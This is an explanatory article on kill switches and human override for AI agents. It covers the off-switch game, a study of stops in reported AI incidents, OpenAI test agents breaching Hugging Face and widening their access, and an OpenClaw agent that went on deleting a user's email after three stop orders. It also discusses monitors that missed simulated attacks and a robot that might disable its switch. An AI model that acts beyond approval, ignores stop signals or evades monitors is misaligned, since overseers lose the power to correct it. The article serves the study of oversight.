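# Kill switches and human override for AI systems: why they are needed, what they cover, and how a signal to stop differs from a halt

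## What are a kill switch, a human override and a halt?

A human override is a person's power to stop, pause, redirect or reverse what an AI system is doing while it runs. A kill switch is a mechanism that carries out an override by stopping the system or cutting off something it needs to act. Escalators, chemical plants and trains had such mechanisms long before computers did. Interest in fitting them to AI has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools over many steps with little human supervision. An agent that gets a fact wrong may delete a file or pay a bill, rather than just show its user a false sentence as a chatbot would.

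### The parts of an AI agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that files an employee's photographed receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should check the expense policy before trying again. Nobody scripts these steps in advance. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs an answer from a person.

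This agent has several parts. The model is the trained network, which outputs only text or data. The orchestrator is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or the expense system. Anthropic notes that without them the model can read the receipt but not file it. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent use an account on those services. All the software runs on servers or other computers. The orchestrator may run on the employee's laptop, the model on its developer's machines and the expense system on a third company's, so a person who wants to stop the agent may be dealing with computers belonging to three different organisations.

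Writers use the word "harness" in different senses. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, uses it for all the software between the model's output and its effects in the world, including memory, permission checks and recovery after an interruption. The orchestrator is the part of this software that drives the loop.

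The most useful fact for anyone who wants to stop an agent is that the model requests actions and the orchestrator carries them out. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. In the receipts case, the orchestrator first sends the model the photos, the employee's request and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool, such as "submit expense", and gives the details to enter, such as a hotel, an amount and a date. At this point nothing has happened in the expense system. The orchestrator reads the request, logs in, files the claim, and sends the outcome back to the model with the conversation so far. The model's next reply either requests another tool or ends the loop. The model receives a tool's description and results but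 not its code, so it doesn't need the password. *Functions*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes the same exchange.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, concludes that any output a model produces to resist shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

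This is true when the person doing the stopping controls the program, but some tools run elsewhere. Anthropic runs web searches, web page retrieval and certain code in a loop on its own servers, and one customer request can trigger several searches before a response comes back. The customer's orchestrator usually receives information about them only after they finish. An enforcement point (a place in the system where actions can be blocked regardless of the model's output) may therefore be outside the customer's control.

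### Override and kill switch

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful human oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override their actions where necessary. Overriding is different from approving. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a feature called Plan Mode shows the user the agent's whole plan, which the user can edit or approve before the agent starts. The user can still intervene at any time while the agent carries out the plan, and only this intervention is an override.

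A person can override an agent without ending its work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes arrangements in which a person can take over an agent's task, or pause the agent and request a change. Reversal is the least reliable of these powers because it depends on what the agent has already done. IMDA notes that mistakes are easy to fix when an agent schedules meetings, but harder when it sends emails to people outside the organisation. A sale or a contract is harder still to undo because it creates obligations to someone else.

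The interventions differ in how much they interrupt. For the receipts agent they would look like this:

| Intervention | What happens | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | A limit on spending or on the number of requests slows the agent | The same task, at a lower rate |
| Pause | The orchestrator suspends the session and keeps its place | Everyone else's sessions; this one can resume |
| Redirect | A person changes the instructions in mid-task | The task, in its new form |
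| Stop one agent | The orchestrator ends the loop, or the agent's credentials stop working | The agents of other employees |
| Stop all agents | The employer shuts down every agent it runs | The model, for its developer's other customers |
| Withdraw the model | The developer stops serving the model to anyone | Jobs that other software had already accepted |

Every row of the table, including the last, has an entry in the right-hand column. If the agent has already placed a payment in a bank's queue, withdrawing the model does not remove the payment. The narrower interventions can also fail to stop everything they are meant to stop. Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies that work in parallel, and stopping the agent that the employee can see may not stop its subagents.

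People use "kill switch" for almost anything in this table. TechTarget, a technology trade publisher, applies it to a button on a dashboard, to a hard stop that cuts network connections and revokes keys, and to a "session quarantine" that only suspends a task until someone has fixed the fault. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests kill switches made of text placed in web pages or other material that the agent reads. The European Union's AI Act refers to a "stop" button, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez's discussion of the term begins with a US export-control directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

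The term "kill switch" can refer to a button that ends one person's session or an order that withdraws a product from all its users, though these mechanisms have little in common. Perez objects that the term makes stopping sound mainly technical, and also binary, as though a single act could stop a machine completely. The objection to "binary" is strong for agents, because one part of the system can stop while another keeps working. The term is still useful if it refers only to the mechanism and leaves open who may use it and whether it succeeds.

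A mechanism of this kind can also work automatically. Every harness that Liu reviewed limits how many times the loop may repeat, and the loop ends at that limit whether or not anyone is watching. TechTarget describes "circuit breakers" that trip when an agent exceeds a spending limit. A person is still responsible for these stops, but made the decision earlier, when setting the limit.

Sources disagree about whether the switch is part of the harness. TechTarget treats it as a separate control system outside the harness, whereas Liu counts the operator's override channels as the harness's outermost layer. Both put the switch outside the model, and their disagreement is partly about terminology, because Liu defines the harness so broadly.

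### The six links of a stop

Suppose now that the receipts agent begins to submit every claim twice. Between that moment and the end of the trouble lie six links:

1. Detection. An accounts clerk notices the duplicates, or a monitoring program that counts submissions raises an alarm.
2. Decision. Someone with the authority to do so, or a rule that such a person set earlier, settles that the agent should stop.
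3. Signal. The decision travels to the system as a halt signal, which is a message or command that asks or orders it to stop.
4. Enforcement. An enforcement point acts on the signal. The orchestrator ends the loop, for instance, or the expense system rejects the agent's key.
5. Safe state. The stopped agent and everything that depends on it cause no further harm. Here that means, among other things, that no duplicate claim is still on its way to being paid.
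6. Confirmation. Someone checks that the stop worked, preferably in the expense system's own records and not only on the dashboard from which the command went out.

People use the word "halt" for both the signal to stop and the result. An implemented halt is the result, a state in which the system can no longer act, whether or not it cooperated. Some stops work only if the system acts on the signal, while others are imposed from outside without its help. An implemented halt does not guarantee a safe state. For example, a halted agent may be unable to file more claims while forty duplicates it already filed still await payment.

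Older technologies have the same links but divide them differently between people and machines. On an escalator, Perez's simplest case, a bystander sees the danger, decides and presses a button, and the machine stops almost at once, usually in a safe condition. A process plant such as a refinery automates much of the chain. Sensors measure a condition such as pressure, logic compares it with a threshold engineers set in advance, and shutdown valves bring the plant to a defined safe state. The order of operations matters because cutting the power to a reaction under heat and pressure can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent.

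On a railway, different people are responsible for different links. The passenger who pulls the alarm may be the only person who has seen the danger, but the alarm has to reach the driver, and controllers must then account for the trains behind and around the one that is stopping. Perez treats the railway as the closest analogy to an AI agent, whose activity is also spread across models, tools, cloud services and the organisations that run them. With the receipts agent, the clerk who detects the duplicates may have no access to the orchestrator, and the engineer who can end the loop may be unable to see the payments queue. If any link fails, the duplicates can keep coming or the payments can still go out, even if the other five work.

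### Identity, constraints and override

Override is one of three kinds of control over an agent. An identity control establishes which agent is acting, and on whose behalf. A constraint control limits what an agent may do, and software or a person checks the limit before the agent acts. An override determines whether activity already under way continues.

IMDA's guidance illustrates what the first two involve in an office. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and a central system should issue and track these identities. Each agent should also have only the access its task requires. IMDA prefers limits that the agent's software enforces, such as making a tool impossible to call, to limits written into the agent's instructions. Anthropic's settings offer a simple form of this by letting the user mark each kind of action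 as always allowed, needing approval or blocked.

The three kinds of control share mechanisms. Revoking a credential, for example, changes what an agent is permitted to do and can also serve as the kill switch. But the controls serve different purposes, and an agent can pass the identity and permission checks when its user has good reason to stop it. The receipts agent may be using the right account and filing only claims of a kind and size that the rules allow when the employee realises that she gave it a colleague's folder.

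## Why does an AI system need a human override?

An AI system needs a human override mainly for situations like that of the employee who gave the receipts agent a colleague's folder. She knows that the agent's claims are wrong, but the agent has no way to find out, and every claim it files gives somebody more to undo.

### The argument in steps

People choose an agent's permissions and tests before it starts work, so these cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. Giving the agent a better goal doesn't solve this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares the difficulty to a problem in the economics of contracts: no employer can write terms that reward the right conduct in every situation, and no designer can do so for an AI system. Tightening permissions until no harmful action is possible would also block useful work, because a tool that can file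 a correct claim can also file a wrong one. Checking each action separately can also miss problems. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts away from its task through steps that each look reasonable, so no single step gives grounds for a stop.

Some harm grows for as long as the system runs. Suppose the agent files a wrong claim every three minutes and the employee notices after two hours. There are already forty wrong claims to undo, but stopping the agent prevents another twenty every hour. An override is therefore most useful against slow, cumulative harm, and can't help when the harm is complete before anyone sees it. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Agents that go wrong gradually may give some warning. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to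 four steps before they occurred.

The agent also can't easily detect its own mistake. If it checks its claims against the receipts in the folder before filing them, they will match. A more capable agent would miss the mistake too, because it would still lack the fact that reveals it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a machine that knows exactly what its user wants may choose an action she knows to be disastrous, if she has a crucial piece of information that it lacks.

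So somebody outside the system must be able to stop it, using information the system doesn't have and a means that doesn't depend on the system's judgement. Automatic stops such as spending limits can do part of this job, but they too cover only what somebody foresaw, and a person is needed for the cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Perez notes that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls a person, and that certified flight-control systems can take control away from the crew. The argument supports adding a human override to automatic stops, but not replacing an automatic stop with a person where the automatic stop would work better.

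The case for a human override does not assume that AI systems resist being stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the existing arguments and experiments on resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. Even if that is entirely right, the employee would still need a way to stop the agent.

### The off-switch game

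In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea as a simple formal game to find out when a machine designed to serve a person does better by letting her switch it off.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options: take an action at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait; or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The action has value U to the human, and the robot being off has value zero. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot aims only to maximize value for the human, so the players have no conflict of interest.

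Suppose a robot is uncertain about U, the value of an action it could take. If it does not consult the human, the best it can do is act when the probability-weighted average, E[U], is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which gives an expected value of max(E[U], 0). If it defers to a fully informed, rational human, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which gives E[max(U, 0)]. Deferring is never worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. The same reasoning underlies a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

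For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, while deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the human prevents.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and the bad one with probability e, which subtracts 6e. Deferring then yields 8 − 14e. This falls below 2 once e exceeds 6/14, or about 43%, and above that rate the robot would serve her better by acting alone. The two kinds of mistake also reduce the payoff by different amounts, as the table shows for several overseers facing the same action.

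| Overseer | Good actions stopped | Bad actions allowed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the robot acts alone | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Errs one time in ten | 10% | 10% | 6.6 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Never presses the switch | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Always presses the switch | 100% | 0% | 0 |

People usually take more care when more is at stake, so a constant error rate is a harsh assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula that reflects this, in which the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)) and β measures how unreliable she is. With β at 10, she would wrongly stop the +10 action about 27% of the time but wrongly allow the −30 action only about 5% of the time, and deferring would yield about 5.6 on average. Their example of someone too unreliable for the job is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving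 car, and they observe that it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

The robot gains from deferring only because it is uncertain about U. If it gives probability 1 to U being +10, then max(E[U], 0) and E[max(U, 0)] are both 10, and consulting the human adds nothing. Any chance that she will err then makes deferring look worse than acting. At an error rate of 5%, the robot would calculate 9.5 for deferring and 10 for acting. This does no harm if the certainty is justified. But if the true odds are still 0.8 and 0.2, deferring would yield an expected 7.3, while the overconfident robot chooses to act, which yields an expected 2.

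A robot with no idea what the human wants cannot pick out a useful action to propose, so making it as uncertain as possible is not a solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Preserving its incentive to wait for the human also reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for agents with many tools.

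The model covers only one decision, does not count time spent waiting as a loss, and assumes the robot can learn about U only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The theorem about incentives also applies only to a machine that weighs its actions in the way the model describes. People who deploy other machines can still use the arithmetic to work out how much a well-informed overseer is worth and how quickly that value falls as she makes more mistakes.

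### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

In the game, there is a working switch and a person beside it. Perez looked for real equivalents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop a coding scheme, had the other 1,400 coded, and excluded 187 of those because AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez did not count a later apology, patch or lawsuit as a stop, or the withdrawal of a product after the harm was over.

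Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding without seeing each other's answers. They agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the values were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, although Perez notes that this measure tends to be low when most cases fall into one category. Perez settled the disagreements under rules registered before the final pass, but had already reviewed the models' disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

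The 80% figure holds up fairly well despite these doubts. The share with no stop was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and settling the contested cases the other way would raise the overall share to about 86%.

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a kill switch in the narrow sense, meaning a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies made 76 of the stops by withdrawing their own products, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist output. Government agencies made 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34.

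The coding also covered what could have stopped the other 972 cases. None was judged impossible to stop even in principle, but the scheme counted a stop as "possible" even if the technology for it had yet to be invented. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but absent, and Perez divided these into 506 cases that lacked a legal authority and 126 that lacked a technology. Where the authority was missing, someone usually had the technical means to stop the system, but no one had the power to require it.

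This last division is the weakest result in the study. One coding rule assigned harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, to the legal category in advance, and Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, which matter most here. Where a stop was possible but absent in these systems, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only five. Perez counted self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 were software agents, so even this is weak evidence about agents like the one filing receipts.

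The study gives good evidence that stops are rare among reported AI harms, but much less evidence of how many of those harms an override would have prevented. The 80% is not a failure rate for kill switches, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include cases where an operator quietly stopped a system in time. A person with a stop button also would not have helped in every case, since some harms take only moments. Perez's own examples of incidents with no stop are two such cases: a Tesla that drove under a trailer its cameras had not distinguished from the sky, and a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall.

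### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, the people who noticed a harmful AI system worked for a different company from those who could switch it off. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. According to Perez, the intruder was a group of about 700 agents that OpenAI had been running in an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that, by Hugging Face's analysis, the hacking lasted from 9 to 13 July.

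Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The company used its own AI tools to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, but could not tell from them which model was behind the intrusion.

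OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, eleven days after the hacking began and a week after it ended, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies began to share what they knew. OpenAI then shut things down in stages.

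| Date in July 2026 | Who acted | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | The test in which the agents were running |
| By 23 July | OpenAI | All reported workloads using that family of research models |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Training and use of the model at issue and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI | One more version from the same family, which OpenAI had missed |

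Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no power over the agents. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, agents inside OpenAI were still widening their access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had the authority to end the test at any time but didn't know that it needed to. It concedes in its report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The company has since revised its response procedure. It told Axios for *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made this claim already knowing how the attack had unfolded.

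The case supports the steps of the argument. OpenAI had several measures to isolate the agents and flag suspicious activity, and it attributes the failure to an unexpected combination of events. The harm grew over days, and people outside the system were the first to recognise it. But the breach also shows that the power to stop a system is of little use to someone who hasn't noticed a problem.

### Overseers who do not act

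A more serious objection is that people often fail to intervene even when they can see a problem and are able to stop it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two people briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. The riders could see the hazard, and any of them could have pressed the button without expertise or special permission.

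Training does not guarantee action either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. They do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. The figure measures how often pilots follow the rule, not how often they crash, but these are professionals with clear instructions and their own lives at stake.

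An employee watching an AI agent has a harder job in some respects. Research that Perez summarises finds that people defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong, a tendency called automation bias, and that they also override systems that are right. Attention fades when a process rarely needs intervention, as is usual with a reliable agent. The 340 incidents in which a stop was available but unused are weaker evidence of the same difficulty, because Perez's rules put many borderline cases into that group.

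Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. According to Perez, Green concluded that the policies make these algorithms seem legitimate by promising a human check that people cannot perform. The person assigned to the check may also take the blame for failures she had no real power to prevent. Perez cites legal scholars who call this person a "liability sponge".

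The off-switch game shows that a weak override is dangerous when it persuades a company to deploy an AI system it would otherwise have held back. In the worked example, an overseer who never presses the switch leaves the average value at 2, the same as having no overseer. One who stops 3% of the bad actions and none of the good ones raises it to 2.18, so on these numbers even a very poor overseer does no harm. If the chance of the −30 outcome is 0.3 instead of 0.2, however, the system acting alone yields an average of −2, and a sensible company would not deploy it. If an override persuades the company to deploy it anyway, and the overseer again stops only 3% of the bad actions, the average is −1.73. The overseer would have to stop more than 22% of the bad actions for deployment to break even.

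Some of these failures have remedies. After the death at Davis station, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone used the emergency button within about two minutes. This single rescue is weak evidence that the riders in February needed a reminder more than a better button. In aviation, the remedy has been automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

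AI developers also use automated monitors to alert people to trouble, but monitors can miss it too. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't predict how often a monitor would miss an ordinary mistake such as a duplicate claim. But they do show that adding a monitor isn't enough to make up for an inattentive overseer.

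### Necessary but not sufficient

The case for a human override is strongest when a system can do harm that nobody foresaw, the harm happens slowly enough for a person to notice, and that person knows something the system does not. Most agents that handle money, files or messages will meet these conditions at some point. Permissions and tests cannot replace an override in these cases, because the people who wrote them did not anticipate the harm.

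When harm is instantaneous, an override must be paired with a safeguard that acts earlier. Perez proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become final, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted file recoverable, so that a person has time to intervene.

Even with enough time, a stop succeeds only if all six steps from detection to confirmation work. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the stop would succeed only about 53% of the time. In the original worked example, an override that stopped 53% of the bad actions and none of the good ones would raise the average value from 2 to about 5.2, but it would still let nearly half of the bad actions through.

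## How does signalling a halt differ from implementing one?

A halt signal can fail even when a person is watching the agent, knows what is wrong and acts at once. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, sent an AI agent three orders to stop deleting her email. The agent kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it and shut it down there.

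### The OpenClaw inbox incident

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she was following it from her phone. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she wrote that she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a reply quoted by PC Gamer (2026), she said that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which the orchestrator shortens the earlier part of a conversation because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. She wrote that the compaction lost her original instruction.

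According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands. One was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep, and another carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

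How much she lost is uncertain. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports hundreds of deleted emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. All these accounts are based on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the episode was not real. OpenClaw's documentation makes her report believable, because it describes two ways in which such messages could have failed.

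Yue offered an explanation for why the agent started deleting without approval, but not for why her messages failed to stop it. The explanation of that failure below is an inference from how the software works.

A chat message to OpenClaw goes through the orchestrator on the user's computer before it reaches the model. The orchestrator allows only one run of the agent at a time in each conversation. *Command queue*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, lists what can happen to a message that arrives during a run. In "steer" mode, the default by mid-2026, the orchestrator lets the agent's current tool calls finish, then adds the message to the model's next input. In "collect" mode, the orchestrator holds all new messages until the run ends, then delivers them together.

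OpenClaw Playbook, an independent guide based on an earlier version of the documentation, gives "collect" as the default mode. If Yue's agent was in that mode, her three orders sat in a queue and would have reached the model only after it had finished working through her inbox. This fits the screenshot well, but she did not report which mode her agent used, and the screenshot would look much the same if the model had received her messages and carried on.

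Her messages could also have stopped the agent by another route. OpenClaw's ordinary software compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases and aborts the run if one matches, without consulting the model. One reply to Yue, quoted by PC Gamer, claimed that the single word "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing, but she never sent that word on its own. Days later, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes that list "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as additions, and give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of punctuation that the comparison would now accept. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of Yue's orders.

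These additions are good evidence that at least two of her orders matched nothing on the list in February. The model could have interpreted "STOP OPENCLAW" but may not have received it in time. The program that could have ended the run immediately only compared the text of her messages with the list.

Ending the agent at the Mac mini bypassed both the queue and the list. The model was still available on its developer's servers, but the program that carried out its requests on Yue's computer was no longer running. Ending the agent could not restore any email it had already deleted. Aborting a run also does not always end everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's instructions are for the user to ask the agent to kill any commands it has left running in the background, so part of the clean-up depends on the agent the user has just tried to stop.

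### Cooperative and forced stops

With her messages, Yue attempted a cooperative stop, which works only if the receiver acts on the signal. Her actions at the computer were closer to a forced stop, which the receiver has no part in carrying out. Operating systems have offered both for decades. To end a process (a running copy of a program) on macOS, Linux and related systems, a user or program can send one of two signals, SIGTERM or SIGKILL.

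SIGTERM is a request for a program to exit. A programmer can write a handler, which is code that runs when the signal arrives, and a good handler saves open files, closes connections and exits. A handler can also do nothing, and a program can be set to ignore SIGTERM. If the program neither handles nor ignores the signal, the operating system ends the process.

A program cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ends the process itself without running any of the program's own code. Because the program cannot clean up first, it may leave a file half written or a multi-step job half done. Administrators therefore usually send SIGTERM first, wait a few seconds, and send SIGKILL only if the process is still there.

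SIGTERM and SIGKILL are both signals, but SIGKILL is more forceful because the kernel acts on it, and the kernel controls whether the process gets any processor time. An order to stop is therefore only as strong as its receiver's control over the activity. An order to a model can at best change the model's next output, while an order to the orchestrator can end the loop, and an order to the operating system can end the orchestrator.

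A forced stop also has limits. SIGKILL ends one process on one computer, and other processes that the program started may keep running.

### What the agent protocols require

An agent often uses tools on somebody else's computer, where its user can't kill a process and depends instead on a protocol, a set of rules for messages between programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other. Both follow an internet convention in which the capitalised word MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice.

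Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules (*Cancellation*, 2026), a server that receives a cancellation message SHOULD stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. It MAY ignore the message if the request is unknown, has already finished or "cannot be cancelled". The protocol does not define what makes a request impossible to cancel, so a payment service can treat every transfer as uncancellable, complete one after the agent has asked it to stop, and still comply.

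An agent that cancels a request may never receive confirmation that the server stopped. MCP describes its cancellation messages as "fire and forget", so the server sends no acknowledgement. If the server carries on and sends a result, the agent SHOULD disregard it because it arrived after the cancellation. An agent that follows these rules treats the work as over whether or not the server stopped.

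The documentation for the Model Context Protocol toolkit for the Ruby programming language describes cancellation as cooperative and states that the toolkit does not forcibly terminate a tool's code. The toolkit passes the tool a token that records whether a cancellation has arrived, and a long-running tool is supposed to check the token regularly and exit early. Without these checks, the tool can run to the end. The server then suppresses the tool's response if it has registered the cancellation by the time the tool returns. From outside, a tool that did everything the user wanted to prevent can therefore look the same as one that stopped.

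Timeouts have a similar weakness. MCP recommends that an agent set a time limit on every request and, when it expires, cancel the request and stop waiting. This reliably ends the waiting, but the work may continue because the receiver doesn't have to comply with the cancellation.

The sender learns more under A2A. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as a way for agents to work together without access to each other's internal state, so a sender cannot look inside the other agent to check whether it has stopped and has to rely on its reply. The receiver can refuse with a TaskNotCancelableError, which appears in the list of A2A errors that General Intelligence Systems publishes. If the cancellation succeeds, the receiver returns a record of the task. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the cancel command in Google's version, adds that "if supported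 one should expect no more task updates". This is an assurance about the messages the sender will receive, which is weaker than one about what the other agent will do.

The Agent Client Protocol, a third standard, also lets the sender tell whether the receiver cancelled. A receiver that cancels replies with a cancelled outcome or a specific error code, and one that doesn't cancel sends its normal response. The previous version of MCP had something similar for long-running jobs, where cancelling a "task" returned its final state (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

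A visible refusal is useful because a user who learns that the payment service won't cancel can still call the bank. But none of these standards lets the sender force a receiver to comply, and every report of success comes from the program that was supposed to stop.

### From a text file to a process kill

Other ways of stopping an agent differ mainly in how many parts of the system have to respond for the stop to work. The table ranks four of them from most to least dependent on the model.

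| Design | What has to work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A file of stopping rules that the agent reads | The orchestrator supplies the text and the model follows it | The model disregards the rules, or compaction removes them |
| A chat message | The orchestrator delivers it in time and the model ends the task | The message waits in a queue |
| A flag that the orchestrator checks before each step | The orchestrator reaches its next check and ends the loop | A long step runs to its end first |
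| A process kill | The operating system ends the orchestrator | Other processes, and jobs on other computers, carry on |

KILLSWITCH.md is an example of the first design. It is a proposed convention for a text file that developers place among a project's other files, next to the one that holds the agent's general instructions. The file sets cost limits, lists forbidden actions and names the people to alert. Its proposers describe it as an emergency stop that halts all agent activity immediately, but a text file can't do that by itself. If a program reads the limits and enforces them, that program is the kill switch and the file holds its settings. If only the model reads the file, it is just an instruction, like Yue's to wait for approval. Written rules can still help by settling in advance when an agent should stop, but whether models obey them has to be tested.

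A flag doesn't depend on the model. Before each step, the orchestrator checks a value that a person can change, and if the value is "stop", it ends the loop. However, the flag can't interrupt a step that has already started. Suppose an agent deletes 200 emails with a single command, at two a second, and the user sets the flag after 15 seconds. By then 30 emails are gone, and the command will delete the other 170 before the orchestrator checks the flag. If the agent has to work in batches of 20, the orchestrator checks every ten seconds, and only ten more emails are deleted. Shorter steps slow the agent somewhat, but they let the flag stop it much sooner.

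OpenClaw's documentation shows two further difficulties in building even this simple kind of stop. First, in the program's "interrupt" queue mode, any new message aborts the current run. That would have worked for Yue, but a message that says only "thanks" also ends the run. Second, the order of operations matters. When a user stops a whole session, OpenClaw cancels the queued instructions before it aborts the active run. In the opposite order, the end of that run could release the next instruction, and the agent would start again when its user thought it had stopped.

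### Alarms and breakers

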